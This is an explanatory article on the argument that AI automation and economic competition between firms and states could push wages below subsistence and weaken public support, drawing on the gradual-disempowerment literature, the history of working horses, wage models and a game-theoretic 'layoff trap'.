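# How economic competition could leave people without a living once AI replaces their work

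## The argument in five steps

Most people live on what they or someone in their household earns from work. Economists and AI researchers have argued, mostly since 2025, that this could stop being possible even if AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them to. They argue that once AI does most work more cheaply than people, competition between firms would eliminate wages, and governments competing with other states would lose their reasons to replace those wages with public support. People who own nothing could then go without food and shelter in an economy far richer than today's. This could happen without anyone intending it, simply because firms and governments try not to fall behind their rivals.

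The main academic version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, puts the economic part more bluntly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts a good deal of it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI (AI that, with robots where the work is physical, can do nearly all paid work at least as well as people) does that work more cheaply.
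2. Firms that keep people lose to firms that do not.
3. States that restrain AI lose to states that do not.
4. A state that no longer needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has less reason to support them.
5. Those who own nothing then have no income.

Without steps 2 and 3, a decent employer could keep its staff and a decent government could slow the change, so the other steps would only describe what callous people might do.

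### Where each step could fail

Machines have taken over human work for two centuries while average wages rose, as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, so step 1 needs a reason to expect AI to be different. Amodei's reason is that AI can do a much broader range of work. A farmhand who lost his job to a threshing machine could go and operate a factory machine, because each machine did only a small part of what people can do. AI that matches most human abilities will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. The standard economic reply is comparative advantage, which means that someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what he is least bad at. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the cost of dealing with a person could exceed the gain, and that the wage might be very low even if it didn't. Low wages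 matter more here than unemployment, because people with jobs may still be unable to afford food and rent. Step 1 is false if there remains a large amount of work that AI can't do, or if automation is slow enough that, as in the model in Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, people always have enough to do and wages can keep rising.

Step 2 depends on competitive pressure, meaning that a firm loses out when it does not do what its rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues note that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions also add to the cost of employing people, and few such costs apply to AI. People stop training for work they expect to lose, which makes them less attractive to employers even before AI arrives. Amodei thinks slow, established firms offer workers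 little protection, because start-ups with few employees can take their customers.

But the pressure disappears where one rule binds every firm. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated content as source material. Senator Josh Hawley has called for another such rule, a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. Step 2 is false wherever such rules cover a whole market, including foreign competitors, but covering foreign competitors requires governments to act.

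A country that bans self-driving trucks will probably pay more for haulage than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, production and administration to fall behind in the same way. Amodei writes that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a deal with them. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a state that taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income could also fall behind the others.

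The extension of step 3 to public support is weaker, because it depends on how much that support costs. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate that if output rose tenfold and US tax revenue rose with it, the country could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay more than $150,000 per adult per year. Their company, Mechanize, wants full automation, in which no task in production needs a person, as soon as possible. Bare survival would cost a fraction of that payment. Step 3 is therefore false if the leading states can agree on limits and check each other's compliance. Its extension to public support is false if keeping everyone alive takes too little of a much larger output to affect the race. The worry would return if the race were so close that one or two per cent of output decided the winner.

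*The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why governments look after people: people bring in money, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by vote or by revolt. Full automation removes the first reason, much as oil revenue is supposed to do in oil states, and the second weakens if AI also does the policing and fighting. Those who accept step 4 disagree about which loss matters. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxes and representation is so important and instead stresses people's ability to rebel, or just not turn up for work. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, adds that people might lose this leverage even if they keep their jobs. If AI runs the factories and drives the trucks while people work as fitness instructors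 and craft brewers, a general strike doesn't stop anything a government needs. People in that world still earn a living, so step 4 can hold even if step 1 does not.

Governments would still have some reason to provide for people, however. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, assumes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Barnett and colleagues point out that public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent, although the rich had strong motives to prevent it. Step 4 is false if voters can still bind governments that no longer need them. The spending record is encouraging, but it comes entirely from a period when states needed most of their people.

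Step 5 is false for anyone who still has some income other than wages, so it does not follow from the other four steps alone.

### Wages and income

Wages are one source of income among several. A person goes under when everything that comes in, added together, falls short of the price of subsistence, meaning the goods that he or she needs to stay alive and housed:

wages + income from property + transfers + help from family + charity + self-provision < price of subsistence

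Falling wages reduce only one term on the left-hand side, but the argument requires the whole sum to fall short for the same person at the same time.

The optimists' argument relies on property. Barnett and colleagues write that most families own something, and that in a vastly richer world even a small holding would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They concede that people with almost no capital might starve, but judge the risk quite small for citizens of high-income democracies. Most people, however, live outside those countries. Owning property may also not help much if it is the wrong kind. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that established elites could mostly miss out on a giant new source of wealth. England's landed aristocracy is the usual example, but the aristocrats did not starve, so their history illustrates a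 shrinking share of wealth better than it illustrates destitution. A harsher possibility, which Kulveit and colleagues take from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, is that people become too weak to defend their property rights at all.

The other terms depend on someone's goodwill or wages. Transfers, which a government pays without requiring work in return, depend on step 4. Help from family mostly comes out of a relative's pay, so it shrinks when wages do. Charity could be large. Amodei reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and he thinks companies might be able to keep paying employees long after they stop being useful. Self-provision, such as growing one's own food, requires land, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people for land and energy. That competition could also raise the right-hand side of the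 inequality. A pension that covers the rent this year may not cover it after demand from data centres and robot factories has pushed up the price of land and power.

So these sources of support would tend to fail together. A person with no property, land or prosperous relative would survive only if a government or donor supported them.

### Control by choice and control by dependence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the broader claim that societies serve their members as well as they do partly because people explicitly control large systems, by voting, choosing what to buy, joining boycotts and going on strike. The systems also depend on people. An economy that runs on human labour has to pay for it, and a state that relies on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them productive and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may matter more than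 explicit control, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The two are also linked. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed near 60 per cent. People can direct the economy through what they buy largely because it pays them for their work. If AI replaces their labour, they also lose influence as consumers. Companies that profit from replacing workers can then use the money to influence law and public opinion in favour of further replacement. On this account, redistribution would help only partly, because the state would no longer rely on its citizens for money and would gain power over them as they came to rely on it.

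The paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but control a shrinking share of the economy and of politics. Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out most of the law. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers lose interest in customers who spend so little. The paper suggests that some things might stay cheap, such as virtual entertainment and drugs that induce pleasant states of mind.

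A shrinking share of the economy does not by itself take people from the milder condition to absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share drops from all of it to 5 per cent, they have five times what they had before. For absolute disempowerment to follow, their share has to fall faster than the economy grows, the price of necessities has to rise faster than their incomes, or the human share has to be so unequally divided that many people get nothing. Each of these could happen, but each needs a separate argument.

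Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the thesis. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, asks when humans were ever in control. Cowen says a lone individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies seldom unite to exploit one. Mowshowitz replies that the thesis does not need anyone to unite, because it is enough for each firm and government to hand decisions to AI to keep up. That seems to be the right reading of the paper. Jedlička (2026) makes a more damaging objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. In the scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies set off movements, counter-movements and reversals. This objection applies to steps 3 and 4, because people would lose their leverage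 gradually and could use what remained to force limits on firms and governments. Jedlička's mechanisms leave open whether they would succeed.

### Poverty, neglect and killing

Discussions of how this could end often conflate three outcomes that require different evidence. Poverty means that people survive but have too little to live decently. Lethal neglect means that people die for lack of food, shelter or medicine that others could have supplied, although nobody set out to kill them. Deliberate killing means that somebody did set out to kill them, and it is usually called mass killing when the victims are a large number of non-combatants.

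Kulveit and colleagues do not make these distinctions. They write that people may become unable to sustain themselves, and also that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful on one point, allowing that people might stay numerous and prosperous yet lose their influence with no realistic way to regain it.

The five steps lead only as far as neglect, because they remove reasons to support people without adding a reason to kill them. A government that gains nothing from its population can ignore it with little effort, while killing takes organisation and provokes resistance. To predict deliberate killing, the argument needs a further premise, for instance that people occupy land the government wants, or that the government fears hungry crowds. Kulveit and colleagues come close to such a premise when they imagine a state that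 regards people as "potential threats or inconveniences". Since neglect doesn't require anyone to order it, evidence that governments seldom destroy their own populations counts against deliberate killing but says little about whether neglect is likely.

Different cases test different steps of the argument. Working horses and economists' models of wages under automation bear on step 1, since they concern workers whose keep can cost more than their work is worth. Firms that dismiss workers who were also customers test step 2. The history of mass armies and the welfare state tests step 3, and also the claim behind step 4 that states look after the people they need. Oil states test step 4 for states that depend little on their citizens' work for revenue. England's handloom weavers and the labourers of Bengal lost their earnings, and what happened to them tests step 5 and shows the difference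 between poverty and lethal neglect. Mass killings by governments test the extra premise the argument would need to go beyond neglect. Retired people are a counterexample to steps 4 and 5, because states support them although they no longer work. Current plans to pay people without work test whether transfers could do the same for everyone else.

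## Horses, engines and wages below the cost of living

For most of the nineteenth century, working horses seemed safe from machines. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

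### The decline of the working horse

American cities gave up their horses before farms did. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). The number of horses and mules on farms rose until 1918, when it reached 26.7 million, then fell to 14.5 million by 1940 and 3.3 million by 1958 (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). England's working horses peaked earlier, at 3.25 million in 1901, and fewer than two million remained by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

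Much of the fall in American horse numbers came from reduced breeding. The real price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half its level in 1915, so raising a foal no longer paid. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the price of a horse, relative to the cost of rearing one, cut the proportion of foals in the herd by 7 to 9 per cent. By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep numbers steady, and the average age of the animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half in 1935. Large-scale slaughter for pet food came later. The number of animals killed in federally inspected plants was equal to 6 per cent of the year's fall in the population in 1940, and 49 per cent in 1956. For the first two decades, owners seem mostly to have let old animals die without replacing them, though Turchin, who studies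 why societies become unstable, calls the episode a "horse genocide". People couldn't adjust to a fall in wages just by having fewer children, because those already alive would still need to eat.

Tractors replaced horses even though horses became cheaper to keep. A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and at the peak in 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules. By 1960 they used 5 million. Tractors ran on fuel, so they freed this land for other crops and pushed down the price of feed, which helped the remaining horses to compete. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* asks how the value of a horse's work could have fallen even faster than the cost of keeping it. Olmstead and Rhode's answer is, in effect, that tractors kept improving. Early models could plough but not cultivate between growing rows. The Farmall of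 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres later let tractors take over hauling as well. Csorba cites a study of southern farms in 1943 that found that replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost per acre by up to half.

For many years, farmers with tractors still found horses or mules worth keeping, because tractors could not do every necessary job. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. By 1954 only about a third did. By 1956 most farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year, mainly for light jobs such as planting.

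The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between workers and horses famous. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that the role of people in production would shrink as the role of horses in farming had. He wrote in 1982 that the past was a poor guide because machines had begun to replace the human nervous system as well as human muscle (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, wrote that a drastic wage cut would delay the adoption of new machines only temporarily, because the machines would keep improving.

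The same article shows why rising output per worker does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable. As farmers get rid of their horses, dividing the harvest by the number that remain makes the "productivity" of horses appear to soar.

For a time, events seemed to support Leontief. American unemployment rose from one business cycle to the next and passed 10 per cent in 1982. But the upward trend then ended, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes. Computers in the 1980s could do a much smaller share of a person's work than a tractor could do of a horse's.

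### Why gains from trade may not buy food

The usual argument against Leontief's prediction is comparative advantage. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that less skilled workers have already survived something like the arrival of AI. Over three centuries, population growth and better transport made them compete with many millions of people who were better than them at every task, yet their incomes rose. He attributes this to skilled people being unable to do everything at once, and expects AI systems to be limited too, because their supply will be neither infinite nor free.

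An example with invented figures shows that the principle can guide a person to better-paid work without guaranteeing enough to live on. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 reports or pack 1,000 boxes in a day, while a person can write one report or pack ten boxes. The machine gives up one report for every box it packs, but the person gives up only a tenth of a report, so the person should pack boxes. If a machine costs $10 a day to build and run, competition between machine owners will bring the price of writing a report or packing a box down to one cent. The person then earns ten cents a day from packing, which is ten times what writing reports would pay but still too little to buy a loaf of bread.

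If machines were so scarce that hiring one cost $10,000 a day, a worker would earn $100 for the same ten boxes. Tabarrok's reply therefore depends on how cheaply owners can add another machine. His historical example doesn't resolve this question, because the skilled people in it also needed food, housing and years of education. Unlike the price of a machine's labour, the price of theirs could never fall below a person's cost of living.

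In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Charles Dillon notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone. Tabarrok accepted in a later post that high wages are not guaranteed everywhere and always. A harder problem, raised by another commenter, is that the land and energy that keep a person alive could instead support more machines.

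### A wage model with fixed land and energy

The following illustration shows how that problem affects wages. It uses the kind of production function that Barnett uses, which economists call Cobb-Douglas:

Y = A · R^0.3 · (L + M)^0.7

Y is output, A is the level of technology, R is a fixed amount of land and energy, L is the number of people and M is the number of machines. Adding L and M together means that one machine does exactly the work of one person. The exponents are assumptions, not estimates. In a competitive market they give the share of income that goes to each input, so 30 per cent goes to the owners of land and energy and 70 per cent pays for work, whoever or whatever does it. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

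w = 0.7 · A · R^0.3 · (L + M)^−0.3

Suppose M rises from zero to 99 times L. The total number of workers, human and machine, is now a hundred times larger, but they have no more land or energy to work with. Output is multiplied by 100^0.7, or about 25. The wage is multiplied by 100^−0.3, so it falls to about a quarter of its earlier level. If output before the machines is set at 100, the money is divided among the following groups.

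| | No machines | 99 machines per person | 99 machines per person and technology about 4 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 2,512 | 10,000 |
| Pay of all people who work | 70 | 17.6 | 70 |
| Income of land and energy owners | 30 | 754 | 3,000 |
| Earnings of machines | 0 | 1,741 | 6,930 |
| Labour share | 70% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

People now do one-hundredth of the work and receive one-hundredth of the pay for it. Machine owners receive most of the rest, but they have to use some of it to build and run the machines. Owners of land and energy see their income rise 25-fold without having to build anything. Technology has to improve about fourfold to return the wage to its starting level, and even then the labour share stays at 0.7 per cent.

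Someone living on a quarter of a typical wage in a rich country would be poor but probably wouldn't starve. If the wage starts at ten times the price of subsistence and technology doesn't improve, owners would have to add about 2,150 machines per person before the wage fell to subsistence. If technology also became three times better, they would have to add about 84,000 per person. A moderate improvement in technology can therefore offset the effect of a very large number of machines on wages, as long as subsistence costs the same as before.

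How far wages could eventually fall depends on the cost of a machine, since owners will keep adding machines until another one would no longer pay for itself. Barnett points out that in an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because workers die and the survivors become scarce enough to earn more. Advanced AI would remove this floor. The lowest possible wage would then depend on the cost of running an AI system, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

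### Land, energy and the price of food

However, subsistence might cost more than before. In the illustration, the income of land and energy owners rises 25-fold while the quantity of land and energy stays fixed, so the rent of each acre also rises 25-fold. People's combined wages were enough to rent all the land and energy more than twice over before the machines arrived, but only 2.3 per cent of it afterwards.

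Better technology does not fix this, because a general improvement raises wages and rents in the same proportion. In the last column of the table, the wage has recovered, but total pay is 70 and rent is 3,000, so workers could still rent only 2.3 per cent of the land and energy. People could buy as many manufactured goods as before but rent only a hundredth as much land. Whether they could survive would then depend on how much land and energy their food, heating and housing require.

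Barnett describes a version of this in which owners turn farmland over to computing hardware, and the growing number of AI systems pushes up the price of land until someone living on wages can't afford enough food. Horses lost land in a similar way. Between 1880 and 1920, American farm animals ate the output of about 22 per cent of all harvested cropland, and once tractors did their work, farmers put nearly all of that land to more profitable uses. But tractors also made feed cheaper, because they didn't need grain. Machines that need land and electricity would compete with people for both, so people might not get even the brief fall in living costs that horses did.

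The weak point in this argument is the assumption that R is fixed. If usable land and energy also grew a hundredfold, the wage in the illustration would not fall. Firms can build more power stations, and a solar farm in a desert uses little land that could grow wheat. Greenhouses and better crops can produce more food per acre. There must be some limit to this growth, but the land and energy people need to live would not become scarce until AI reached it. Local shortages could appear much sooner, such as where a data centre and a town draw on the same grid. Regulators could deal with those, and a household that owned its home and some land would be partly protected even if they did not.

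### When some tasks remain for people

The illustration also assumes that a machine can do everything a person can. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* starts instead from a long list of small tasks, ordered by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Adding up a column of numbers is near the bottom, while walking on uneven ground is surprisingly high. At any moment, people and machines can both do the tasks below a certain threshold, but only people can do those above it. The threshold rises steadily as computing improves.

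The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the whole economy. Automation can therefore raise wages at first. Machines take over the simpler tasks, people move to the ones that machines can't do, and their work becomes more valuable because the rest of production depends on it. But as machines take over more complex tasks, there may be more people than the remaining tasks require. Some of them then have to compete with machines on automated tasks, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. This can happen even when there are still many tasks that machines can't do.

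Investment works in the opposite direction. The more machines there are, the more output depends on the tasks that only people can do, and the higher the wage. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Its result depends on the upper end of the list:

- If there is no limit to how complex human tasks are, and enough of them remain however far the threshold rises, wages can rise for ever.
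- If there is no limit but the remaining tasks become rare too quickly, wages eventually collapse.
- If there is a limit, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save and invest.

The third case seems the most natural reading of advanced AI, since a human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. "Collapse" here means that wages fall to what an equivalent machine earns. Whether a person could live on that again depends on the cost of machines and the price of food.

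Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, automation takes over a constant fraction of tasks in each period, and output and wages both grow at roughly the pace of the past century. In the second and third, it takes over all tasks within 20 years and within five years. Output then grows about ten times as fast, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI automates a large amount of work quickly but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. This recovery is reassuring for people with savings, but people without savings would have to survive until wages rose.

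Their model is also relevant to the argument that automation always creates new work. Tabarrok points out that workers have received between 50 and 60 per cent of output for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800. He attributes this partly to new tasks, such as building and supervising the machines. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine abilities people already had. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. Tabarrok's evidence all comes from a period when machines had only a few of these abilities, so it cannot show what would happen when they have them all.

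Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions change the result considerably. One adds fixed resources such as minerals, which makes the outlook for wages worse, as in the illustration above. The other has AI speed up innovation, which raises the earnings of all inputs, including wages. They also find that deliberately slowing automation can bring workers large gains but means giving up a growing fraction of output. That lost output would tempt firms and states to abandon the slowdown in steps 2 and 3 of the argument.

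### Estimates for 2030 and beyond

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a more recent working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models how three rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. It assigns no probabilities to the three scenarios. In the modest scenario, output is 1.6 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and in the substantial one it is 8.3 per cent higher. The median answers in the paper's survey of 10,980 American adults were close to the substantial scenario.

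In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32 per cent higher than without AI and growing by 15 per cent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is unemployed, and those who still have jobs earn 11.5 per cent less than they otherwise would. Other workers, such as electricians and builders, earn 34 per cent more. The share of output paid to workers falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Because output is larger, their total pay is almost the same as without AI, and nearly the whole gain goes to the owners of capital.

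Even in this scenario, wages stay far above subsistence. But it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and the displaced office workers find jobs in physical work. The economy it describes therefore still has many tasks for people. Korinek and Suh's earlier model also allows wages to grow under that condition. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they don't model robots. They write that the effects in labour-market data so far have been muted, which fits both the modest scenario and the early part of the extreme one.

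The paper explains why many economists expect wages to rise in the long run. If firms can always build more machines and workers remain the scarce input, the return on capital settles back to its usual level and the gains in productivity go to workers. In the illustration with fixed land, machines replace workers completely, so the gains go to landowners. Most of the disagreement about long-run wages is about which input will be hardest to increase once AI can do most work.

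The scenarios may also understate the speed of change. Korinek and colleagues find that AI-assisted research adds well under 1 per cent to productivity by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back. They note that their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce the explosive growth in a newer model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). Faster growth would bring more wealth to share, but it could leave less time for new capital to raise the value of human work.

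Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, is one of the few people who have put a probability on wages falling below subsistence. He guesses the chance is roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. The two figures rest on different arguments. In the short run, he worries that firms could multiply AI systems much faster than the factories, railways and other equipment they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge effort. If they did, labour of all kinds would be plentiful and equipment scarce, which would push wages down.

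His longer-run estimate depends on the limits of technology. Productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth has to slow eventually. When it does, land and energy limit output, and adding AI systems lowers wages, much as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

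The logic is sound, but it gives little basis for predicting dates. The limit must bind within 30,000 years, but the second figure requires AI to bring the economy close to its physical limits by 2125. Barnett thinks those limits are still far off. He also allows for rules that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to govern or manage. He calls his numbers guesses and offers no calculation for them. They are useful mainly as a sign that an economist who is optimistic about technology finds wages below subsistence quite possible. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare because he expects people to live on investments, public support and charity.

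### How people differ from horses

Horses did not vanish completely. A 1999 survey cited by Olmstead and Rhode counted 5.3 million in the United States, about a fifth of the farm population at its peak. Owners kept almost all of them for recreation. People no longer needed horses for work but liked them enough to pay for their keep.

People may like other people even more. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that customers go to plays, sports matches and bars partly for human company, and that good teachers and therapists form bonds that matter to their students and patients. People still earn a living from playing chess, even though computers are far better than any grandmaster. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might reserve for people even when a machine could do it, such as the work of priests and judges. In their model, wages can keep growing under full automation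 if there are enough of these jobs.

This reply is stronger than it may seem. In the illustration with 99 machines per person, spending 2.8 per cent of output on human services would restore people's original pay. Three per cent of output would also be enough to rent a tenth of the land and energy. However, the money would have to come from the owners of machines and land, and they might spend it on a few favourites, such as several thousand famous musicians, leaving everyone else without a living. Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in how easily AI can replace them, a shrinking group of superstars can earn ever more while most people's labour loses its value.

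In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee also listed abilities they thought would protect workers for at least another decade, including common sense, new ideas and dexterity, but they did not claim this protection would last indefinitely. Customers' preference for being served by a person is likely to protect workers for longer than abilities do, because better machines don't remove that preference.

Unlike horses, people can own property, including the machines that replace them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of all wealth. If the poorer half held 5 per cent of the land and machines in the illustration, they would receive about 125, compared with the 35 that half the population previously earned in wages. Even if the machines only covered their own costs, 5 per cent of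 the land and energy would bring in about 38. These are averages, however. Many poorer families have only debts, and much of what the others own is furniture, cars and perhaps part of a house.

People can also use politics, as Leontief recognised. According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), he joked that horses with a vote might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". He wanted shorter working hours and public payments that would keep family incomes rising, not a halt to the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that voters can restrict technologies or redistribute capital, and that people who feel abandoned can revolt. Retired people are better evidence than horses of whether voters can still secure public support once they no longer work.

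Turchin explains the difference in terms of social power. Horses had none, while American men without college degrees had some and fared better than horses but worse than other Americans. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and he cites research attributing this more to lost bargaining power than to supply and demand. He also argues that discontent rarely changes a government without organisers, who usually come from frustrated members of the educated elite. AI now threatens the jobs of lawyers and other graduates too, so displaced workers might find capable leaders among them. Turchin expects the usual result to be revolution or civil war.

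## Firms that replace workers and lose their customers

In the wage models above, somebody always buys what the machines produce. But workers are also customers. When a firm dismisses its staff, it saves their wages, while the shops, landlords and manufacturers that those workers paid lose income. Economists call this a demand externality, because most of the loss falls on firms that had no say in the decision. If the losses are large enough, firms as a group would earn more by keeping people in work, so step 2 of the argument needs a reason why firms would replace them anyway.

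In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas offer an explanation of why firms might replace their workers and so lose their customers. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, Ganz (2026) identifies this explanation with Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which firms do what they must to survive and together damage the economy they depend on.

### A trap for ten firms

In the model, identical firms sell to the same customers. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, and AI can do each task as well as a person for less money. Workers spend part of their wages on the firms' products, while other customers spend a fixed amount whatever happens to jobs. A dismissed worker recovers only part of the lost pay, through a new job or public support, and every firm knows all of this.

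Suppose a worker at one of ten firms earns 50 and spends 40 of it on what the ten firms sell, and AI would do the same work for 20. A firm that replaces the worker saves 30. If the worker finds no other income, the ten firms lose 40 in sales, or 4 each. They still produce as much as before, so their costs don't fall with their sales, and the whole 40 comes out of profit. The firm that replaced the worker gains 26 (the 30 it saves minus its own lost sales of 4). The other nine lose 36 between them, so the ten firms together are 10 worse off.

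If each firm has one such worker to replace, a single firm's profit changes as follows.

| | Rivals keep their workers | All nine rivals replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its worker | 0 | −36 |
| Firm replaces its worker | +26 | −10 |

Each firm is 26 better off replacing its worker, whatever its rivals do. So all ten replace their workers, and each ends up 10 worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Explaining the problem to the firms doesn't solve it, and neither does a promise to keep workers on, because every firm gains 26 by breaking the promise.

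In general, let s be the saving per worker, ℓ the total loss of sales and N the number of firms. A firm automates when s is greater than ℓ/N, but the firms benefit as a group only when s is greater than ℓ. They are in the trap whenever s lies between ℓ/N and ℓ, as 30 lies between 4 and 40.

Firms as a group may still want some automation. Suppose each dismissal costs them only 20 in sales, and the cost of automating a task rises by 0.4 with each further 1 per cent of tasks, because the remaining tasks suit AI less well. Joint profit is then highest when firms automate 25 per cent of their tasks, but each firm acting alone automates 70 per cent. Falk and Tsoukalas want to remove this excess. A ban on automation would go too far, because it would also stop the automation that raises joint profit.

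### Why more competition makes it worse

A firm with more rivals bears a smaller share of the damage it does. The next table uses the first example, in which each replacement saves the firm 30 and costs all firms combined 40.

| Number of firms | Lost sales borne by the firm that automates | Its gain per replaced worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 26 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 29.6 |

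Firms as a group lose 10 per worker in every row, but only the monopolist bears the whole loss itself. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the most excess automation in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support, and not among dominant technology companies. Better AI adds to the problem because, if it produces more per task than a person, a firm can use it to take customers from its rivals, but the rivals do the same and no firm's market share grows.

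Monopolies don't necessarily protect jobs. The monopolist in the table keeps its workers because they spend most of their pay on its products. A real electricity company with no competitors could dismiss its entire staff and lose hardly any sales, since they buy most things elsewhere. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that an economy has many sectors, and argue that this makes the problem worse, because layoffs in one sector reduce sales in all the others. It also means that if firms in one industry agreed to limit layoffs, they would get little of the benefit themselves.

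### Why a basic income leaves the incentive in place

A basic income, paid equally to everyone, would raise sales for all ten firms. But a firm would get those extra sales whether or not it replaced its worker, so it would still gain 26 by replacing them. The payment might even increase the excess slightly, because higher profits would attract new firms and leave each one with a smaller share of the damage. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. At a rate of 50 per cent, the firm keeps 13 of its 26, so it still gains by replacing its worker.

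Giving workers shares in the firms helps somewhat, because part of the profit comes back as sales. If workers in the example received half of all profits, each firm would act as though it bore about 6 of the lost 40 instead of 4. Even if workers received all the profits, each firm would act as though it bore only about 14, well short of the 30 it saves. Firms also wouldn't offer such shares voluntarily, because a firm would get back about 8 cents in sales for each dollar it gave its workers.

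Retraining could in principle remove the excess automation. If dismissed workers found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, firms would lose no sales. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, since most of the extra spending would go to their rivals. But workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings, so Falk and Tsoukalas expect retraining to reduce the excess but not end it. Wage insurance, which pays workers part of their lost earnings, would also reduce the lost sales. If it covered half of the lost income, lost sales would fall from 40 to 20, and the ten firms together would gain 10 from each worker replaced.

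Bargaining between a firm and its own workers leaves out the other firms, whose owners bear most of the loss. Firms could instead bargain with one another. In the example, a group of eight would bear 32 of every 40 in lost sales, so its members would be better off keeping their workers. But each member could still gain 26 by quietly breaking the agreement, and the others might not find out until that member had taken their customers.

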